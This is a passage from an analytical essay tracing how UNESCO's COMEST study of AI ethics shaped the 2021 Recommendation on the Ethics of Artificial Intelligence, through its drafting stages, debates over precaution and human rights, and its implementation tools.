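Good governance is the most concrete of the twelve principles, since anyone can check whether a government has published a report. Most of the others need much more interpretation. Autonomy and responsibility were both among the seven values of 2017, while flourishing resembles beneficence and inclusiveness covers part of justice. Privacy is no longer listed separately, presumably because it is a human right, although the crowd-counting example depends on it. Avoiding harm, which had been COMEST's "red line", has no principle of its own either. None of the twelve distinguishes between machines that learn and machines that do not.

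UNESCO explains that COMEST distilled these ideas from existing conventions and literature to find principles on which people already agreed. This made them easier for governments to accept, but it also makes COMEST's influence harder to trace, because a later text's call for transparency or accountability could have come from many other sources.

Precaution is not among the study's twelve principles, and UNESCO does not mention it when summarising the study for the Executive Board, the body of member states that prepares the General Conference's work. Sustainability comes closest, but it involves weighing benefits against environmental harm, which people can do even when the harm is well known. The omission is most noticeable in the study's introduction, where the group reports Stephen Hawking's fear that AI might threaten humanity's existence. The experts of 2005 had made an exception for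 harms on that scale, allowing precaution even when such harms were improbable. The group does not discuss there whether that exception applies to AI.

### Why a Recommendation

UNESCO had three kinds of instrument to choose from. A convention binds the states that ratify it. A declaration sets out principles meant to inspire states, according to a library summary from the Austrian Academy of Sciences. In a recommendation, according to UNESCO, the General Conference formulates principles and norms and invites member states to take "whatever legislative or other steps may be required" to apply them. States do not ratify a recommendation, but they are expected to report on what they have done about it, generally every four years. The Right to Education Initiative's *UNESCO instruments* describes states as politically and morally obliged to carry out recommendations, though these have no legal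 force.

The working group compared a declaration with a recommendation and preferred the recommendation, which was a departure from UNESCO's habit. Four of the five instruments that UNESCO cited as evidence of its experience in ethics were declarations, on the human genome, genetic data, bioethics and climate change. UNESCO argued that a recommendation would be more flexible and better suited to complex ethical questions because it is non-binding and concerned with principles and norms for international regulation.

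Flexibility is a good reason to choose a recommendation over a convention, but a weak reason to choose one over a declaration, which is also non-binding. When UNESCO was planning its bioethics declaration, its International Bioethics Committee had used a similar argument in favour of a declaration, saying that this form suited a constantly changing field and would attract the widest agreement.

Members of the Executive Board gave better reasons when they discussed the study in April 2019. Many pointed out that a recommendation would affect policy as well as set out principles, and that the reports would help countries learn from one another. A government that has to describe its measures every few years may at least ask its ministries what they have done. But it can also submit a flattering report, or none, so a recommendation has only a modest advantage over a declaration.

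### How member states responded

The Board welcomed the study and agreed that AI is not neutral, because its data can make it biased. It also noted that no internationally accepted ethical framework covered all uses of AI. In its formal decision, however, the Board gave most prominence to developing countries' concern that AI would widen the gap between them and richer countries. It wanted developing countries to receive technology, training and access to data. It also asked for enough face-to-face negotiations between governments, and for a report on what other international organisations were doing, so that UNESCO would not duplicate their work.

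In November 2019, the General Conference decided that UNESCO should prepare a recommendation on AI ethics. UNESCO's *Final Report by the Rapporteur of the Intergovernmental Meeting* (2021) quotes the resolution, which called this "timely and relevant". The Director-General was to submit a draft to the next session, in 2021.

UNESCO's 2020 working paper calls COMEST's work the "technical basis" for this decision. This is direct evidence that member states had the study before them and used it, but weaker evidence that it persuaded them. UNESCO's rules require a preliminary study before the General Conference considers a new instrument, so the organisation would have needed one whatever COMEST's views were. Interest was also growing before the commission began its work. Brazil and Turkey had organised a seminar on AI at UNESCO in June 2018, two months before the Director-General's request.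 The group's clearest contribution was to recommend a specific kind of instrument and list principles for it, which gave governments a proposal they could accept, amend or refuse.

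## The Recommendation, 2020 to 2026: what was kept, what was dropped and how it has been used

In March 2020 UNESCO's Director-General appointed 24 independent experts to write the Recommendation. This Ad Hoc Expert Group (AHEG) met online because of the pandemic and took about six weeks to produce UNESCO's *First Version of a Draft Text of a Recommendation* (2020), dated 15 May. A public consultation then drew more than 50,000 comments, and by 7 September the experts had revised the text into UNESCO's *First Draft of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2020).

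Governments then took over. According to UNESCO's record of the negotiations, 48 states commented in writing, and delegates spent more than 40 hours on over 300 amendments between two formal meetings. They finished UNESCO's *Draft Text of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) on 25 June 2021, and the General Conference adopted the *Recommendation on the ethics of artificial intelligence* (2021) on 23 November. Comparing the four texts shows when an idea was added or dropped. It is harder to tell who was responsible for changes after September 2020, because UNESCO's staff also edited the text in early 2021 to incorporate the written comments.

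### People and citations

Emma Ruttkamp-Bloem, a philosopher at the University of Pretoria, was a direct link between COMEST and the drafting. She was already a member of the commission when the expert group elected her chair, according to Engineering News' *South African professor elected to chair Unesco expert group on AI*. A biographical note, IAEA's *Emma Ruttkamp-Bloem* (2020), gives her COMEST term as 2020 to 2023, and a later membership list on the document-sharing site Policy Commons extends it to 2027. The working group had finished its study of AI in February 2019, before she joined, so she was not simply continuing her own work. She could easily bring COMEST's ideas to the expert group, but her position does not show which of them the group adopted.

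The drafters certainly had the 2019 study. The April 2020 working paper that UNESCO prepared for them calls COMEST's work the technical basis for UNESCO's decision, but only in a heading. The text below that heading describes the study as the technical basis for *discussion* at the General Conference.

UNESCO also compared COMEST's twelve principles with fifteen on which a United Nations round table had reached a preliminary consensus. Six of the twelve have a close counterpart among the fifteen: inclusiveness, autonomy (which the round table called human control), explainability, transparency, responsibility and accountability. Their presence in the Recommendation is therefore weak evidence of COMEST's influence. "Awareness and literacy" is better evidence, because COMEST used that name in 2019, the round table had no such principle, and all four texts use it as the title of a principle.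 COMEST also proposed regular government reports on AI in policing, intelligence and security. The final text asks only that oversight bodies be able to monitor AI in sensitive areas such as law enforcement, and does not mention intelligence services there.

All four texts cite COMEST's 2019 study, in a passage on the Recommendation's special attention to education, science, culture and communication. In 2020 the experts also listed the OECD's AI principles, the guidelines of the European Union's expert group and many other frameworks in the preamble. Government delegates, who were cutting long lists and not ranking their sources, moved these lists to an annex of the meeting's report. This left COMEST's study as the only earlier work on AI ethics that the Recommendation names.

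### How the wording changed

| | May 2020 | September 2020 | June and November 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of AI | None fixed; "technological systems" | None fixed; "technological systems" | None fixed; "systems" |
| How AI changes people's understanding of themselves | A necessary part of AI ethics | A long-term concern | A long-term concern |
| Principles | Two groups | One list | One list |
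| Harm | No "excessive" infringement of values | Measures against any possible harm | The same, plus a line against social scoring and mass surveillance |
| Precaution | Absent | An environmental practice | The precautionary principle, in the chapter on the environment |

UNESCO's staff had advised against an authoritative definition of AI because the term has many meanings and the technology keeps changing. They suggested describing what AI does, as COMEST had when it described machines that imitate some functions of human intelligence. The experts followed this advice and described AI as systems that process information in a way that "resembles intelligent behaviour".

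The details of the draft's description of AI came from sources other than COMEST. In the May draft, AI systems are "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy", words that also appear in the OECD's 2019 Recommendation on AI. The draft's list of methods closely matches a definition that the European Union's expert group published in 2019. Both start with machine learning (including deep learning and reinforcement learning), then list machine reasoning (including planning, scheduling and search) and robotics (including sensors and actuators). These matches are stronger evidence of borrowing than anything connecting the draft's description of AI to COMEST.

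Governments later argued over whether to call AI systems "technological" or "socio-technological". The second term would have made people and institutions part of the system. In the child-welfare example from the 2019 study, the system would include the software, the staff who read the risk scores and the officials who chose the data. The delegates settled the argument by deleting the adjective. In 2020 the experts had also listed robotics among the methods of AI, but this had changed by June 2021, and the final text lists robots among the things in which people can use AI.

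### Human self-understanding

In their May 2020 draft, the experts divided the ethics of AI into two sets of questions and called both necessary. One concerned AI's concrete effects on people and societies. The other concerned the interaction between people and AI, and what it means for "our understanding of both human beings and technologies". The passage is very close to Verbeek's theory of technological mediation. Verbeek had become COMEST's chair the year before, but the draft is a joint text and does not identify the author of any passage.

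The experts removed the passage in September. They kept "human self-understanding" as one item in a list of concerns that AI might raise "in the long term", which gives the idea a much smaller role. According to mediation theory, such changes in understanding are already happening. Existing ultrasound scans, for example, affect how expectant parents see the fetus.

Other parts of the final text are closer to the original idea. In the preamble, governments recognise that AI influences human thinking and could disrupt local ethical standards and values. They also ask for research into how long-term contact with AI changes people's behaviour and habits. COMEST's 2017 robotics report had recommended a similar study of robots that would also cover changes in values. The experts had asked for the AI research as early as May 2020, and their request stayed in the final text without the theory behind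 it.

In September the experts also dropped the division of the principles into two groups. The May draft had one group for the interaction between people and AI, including privacy, human oversight and proportionality, and another for the properties of AI systems themselves. The division was hard to maintain because some principles concerned both people and systems. The experts listed responsibility and accountability as properties of AI systems, though they insisted in the same draft that only people and legal entities can be responsible. They put fairness in that group too, although the fairness of a risk score depends partly on what officials do with it. A single list was the better choice, but the experts also lost the useful observation, made when introducing the groups, that AI can improve or worsen people's own agency as well as give machines more to decide.

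### Consequences instead of predictability

None of the four texts includes COMEST's 2017 framework, which matched rules to how predictable a robot is. Under the final text, human–robot interaction must follow the same values and principles as every other use of AI, whether or not the robot learns.

Under the Recommendation, safeguards depend on how much damage a decision could do. People should make the final decision where the effects are irreversible or hard to reverse, or where lives are at stake. Anyone affected by a decision should receive a meaningful explanation unless the effect is temporary, easily reversible or otherwise low-risk. Governments may also match the certification of AI systems to the sensitivity of the field where they are used.

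This is an improvement for most purposes, because an unpredictable film-recommendation system may endanger no one, while a simple, predictable formula can wrongly deny thousands of people a benefit. Predictability still matters for testing, since a company cannot rely on a single check of a system that keeps learning. The Recommendation covers this case only indirectly, through monitoring throughout a system's life and repeated certification where necessary.

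The Recommendation kept almost all of COMEST's position on responsibility. Governments agreed that ultimate responsibility must always lie with people or legal entities, and that AI systems should not have legal personality. Japan accepted the text but asked the meeting to leave the question open, as there was no international consensus. The Recommendation also includes the demand for traceability that COMEST had made of robots.

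The Recommendation did not keep the commission's "red line" in its original form. In 2017 COMEST had wanted a complete ban on autonomous weapons. The September draft included "weaponization" in its list of ethical issues, but by June 2021 "dual use" had replaced it. The final text has a more general provision that life and death decisions should not pass to AI systems "as a rule", which leaves room for exceptions.

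### Harm and precaution

The wording on precaution became stricter between May and September 2020. The experts' May draft had a principle called "Proportionality", under which AI should not exceed what is necessary for a legitimate aim and should not infringe the draft's values excessively. By September the principle had become "Proportionality and do no harm". The new version dropped the word "excessive" and required risk assessment and measures "to preclude the occurrence of such harm" whenever any harm to people or the environment was possible.

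COMEST's experts used proportionality in their 2005 report to limit precautions, so that nobody would ban an activity over a small danger. In the Recommendation, it limits the technology, and those who want to use AI have to justify their choice. The Recommendation also refers to necessity and legitimate aims, terms that courts use in human rights law to judge whether a government may restrict a right. Human rights law is therefore a more likely source for this principle than the 2005 report.

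The new clause on harm resembles precaution but lacks the conditions that made COMEST's version workable. The 2005 definition required harm to be scientifically plausible and morally unacceptable, and decision-makers had to weigh the consequences of not acting. In the Recommendation, any possible harm is enough to trigger the clause. Suppose a hospital wants to use software to look for tumours in chest scans. The software may miss some, and the only certain way to preclude that harm is not to use it. But tired radiologists miss tumours too, and patients may die because the hospital rejected the software.

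This is the old objection that precaution forbids everything, and the Recommendation answers it only in general terms. Where principles conflict, those responsible should assess each case with proportionality and human rights in mind. A sensible hospital would compare the software's errors with its doctors' and keep a doctor in charge of the diagnosis, as the chapter on health also requires. But to reach that decision, it would read the clause on harm less than literally.

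The word "precaution" first appears in the September 2020 draft, as an example of the environmental standards that everyone involved with AI must follow. The precautionary principle itself was added between then and June 2021, in a paragraph on choosing AI methods that use less data and energy. Under that paragraph, governments should require evidence that an AI application will have its intended effect, or that safeguards can justify its use. If neither is possible, "the precautionary principle must be favoured". UNESCO's record of the negotiations does not identify who proposed the addition.

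COMEST's 2005 definition applied when there was plausible evidence of harm, whereas this sentence applies when there is a lack of evidence that the application works or has adequate safeguards. That puts a heavier burden on whoever wants to use AI. The principle could apply to a company's energy-intensive system of doubtful value even if nobody had a specific theory of how the system might hurt people. The Recommendation neither defines the principle nor cites the 2005 report, and by 2021 dozens of treaties and laws contained some version of the principle, so the use of the name is weak evidence that the Recommendation adopted COMEST's version.

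In May 2020 the experts wanted continuous research into the risks of long-term AI "to avoid catastrophic harms". By September they had kept the research but dropped the reference to catastrophe, which is also absent from the final text. Precaution therefore entered the Recommendation mainly as a response to AI's environmental impact, just as catastrophic harms dropped out of it.

### Ethics and human rights

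The sharpest argument over the Recommendation's foundations concerned human rights law. In September 2020 the experts wrote that ethics was more than law, human rights or a "normative add-on to technologies", and should guide technology from the beginning. Some governments worried that readers would think human rights were unfit for the age of AI and should be replaced by ethics. The expert group's chair assured them that nobody intended this, but they still insisted on a clear order, with human rights law as the most important source and ethics providing guidance as technology changes.

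Global Partners Digital (GPD), a human rights organisation, had pressed for this. Its paper *UNESCO’s Draft Recommendation on ethics and AI* (April 2021) argued that human rights law already covers most of the problems AI causes, such as discrimination and loss of privacy, and that an alternative based on ethics might give governments an excuse to avoid their obligations. The danger is real, because a government can interpret "ethical values" more or less as it likes, whereas rights are backed by treaties and, in many countries, courts. But a right to privacy does little to settle whether robots should care for lonely people who agree to it. Human rights are a minimum, and people can still ask what kind of technology they want once everyone's rights are secure.

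COMEST had put human rights first on its own list in 2019, so the governments did not overturn its principles, but they narrowed the independent role that the experts had given to ethics. They also strengthened several protections, most visibly by stating that AI systems "should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance purposes". GPD welcomed that line in an August article with the same title and noted that it matched efforts in the European Union to ban such systems.

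### Putting it into practice

States apply the Recommendation "on a voluntary basis". Russia proposed the phrase, and the other governments accepted it, although several thought it was already implied. Much of the practical work therefore depends on two tools that UNESCO was asked to develop under the Recommendation and published in 2023.

A readiness assessment is meant to show a government how well prepared the country's laws, institutions, schools, science and infrastructure are for putting the Recommendation into effect. An ethical impact assessment examines a particular AI system, ideally before anyone uses it.

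A county considering a child-welfare tool like Allegheny's could use the second kind. Under the Recommendation, it would first ask whether AI is appropriate for the task. If so, it would choose a method, and should reject that method if using it would violate human rights. The assessment should include outside reviewers and take account of citizens' views. Someone might then notice that public records cover poor families much more fully than wealthy ones. Involving outsiders fits the 2019 working group's doubt that a human "in the loop" is enough, and the final text's statement that oversight means public oversight as well as supervision by individuals.

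Russia objected to the tools during the negotiations. Its delegates wanted both assessments to be available only on request and thought that evaluation was not UNESCO's job. Others replied that UNESCO regularly develops such methods and that the text already limited its help to "interested" states. That limit protects governments from unwanted inspection, but it also lets those with the most to hide opt out.

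The number of countries that complete a readiness assessment is a poor measure of the Recommendation's success, because a government may learn a great deal about the gaps in its laws without changing any AI system in the country. Better evidence would be that a government passed a law or withdrew a harmful system because of the assessment.

### Too much, or too little?

In April 2021 GPD also complained that the draft contained about 100 policy recommendations in no order of priority. It said important ones, such as impact assessment and transparency, were lost among peripheral matters, including AI in museums and guidance on human–robot interaction. The final text has the same defect, so a small ministry that wants to begin with the three most urgent measures cannot tell from it which they are.

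Human–robot interaction was an unfortunate example, though. The guidance also covers chatbots and artificial companions for children and adults, and asks governments to make sure people know when they are dealing with a machine and can refuse to do so. GPD wrote before chatbots became part of daily life for much of the world's population. COMEST and the experts who drafted the Recommendation were right to treat these relationships as a separate ethical question.

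GPD's objection to the passages on human oversight is only partly fair. In August it criticised the rule on life and death decisions as too weak, and wanted human oversight wherever an AI decision could have legal effects or serious consequences for human rights. The final text also requires a human decision where the effects are hard to reverse, and people should be able to learn the reasons for a decision that affects their rights and ask a member of staff to review it. GPD's version would still be clearer. A refused visa or a short prison sentence can do serious damage, but officials could argue for a long time about whether it is "difficult to reverse".

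GPD's last worry was that ethical impact assessments might distract governments from assessments based purely on human rights. The Recommendation reduces this risk by making human rights obligations part of every ethical assessment. Whether this works depends on the assessors. They may find it easier to discuss "quality of life", which the Recommendation leaves individuals and groups to define, than to conclude that their own government is breaking the law.

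### The same procedure for neurotechnology

The expert group that wrote the Recommendation continued its work after the text was adopted. World Science Forum's biography *Professor Emma Ruttkamp-Bloem* (2022) describes her as a member of the AHEG working on implementation and as COMEST's rapporteur, so the two bodies still shared a member.

UNESCO has since used the same procedure for neurotechnology, which reads or alters brain activity. The AI Recommendation had already asked governments to consider AI-powered brain–computer interfaces in order to protect dignity and autonomy. In November 2023 member states decided to prepare a separate Recommendation on neurotechnology, and the Director-General again convened an Ad Hoc Expert Group of 24, which met in Paris in April 2024, according to Yonah's *The First Meeting of the Unesco Ad Hoc Expert Group* (2024). The General Conference adopted the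 new Recommendation in November 2025. UNESCO evidently thought the procedure had worked well enough to repeat, but a group with the same name and size could have written a very different kind of ethics.
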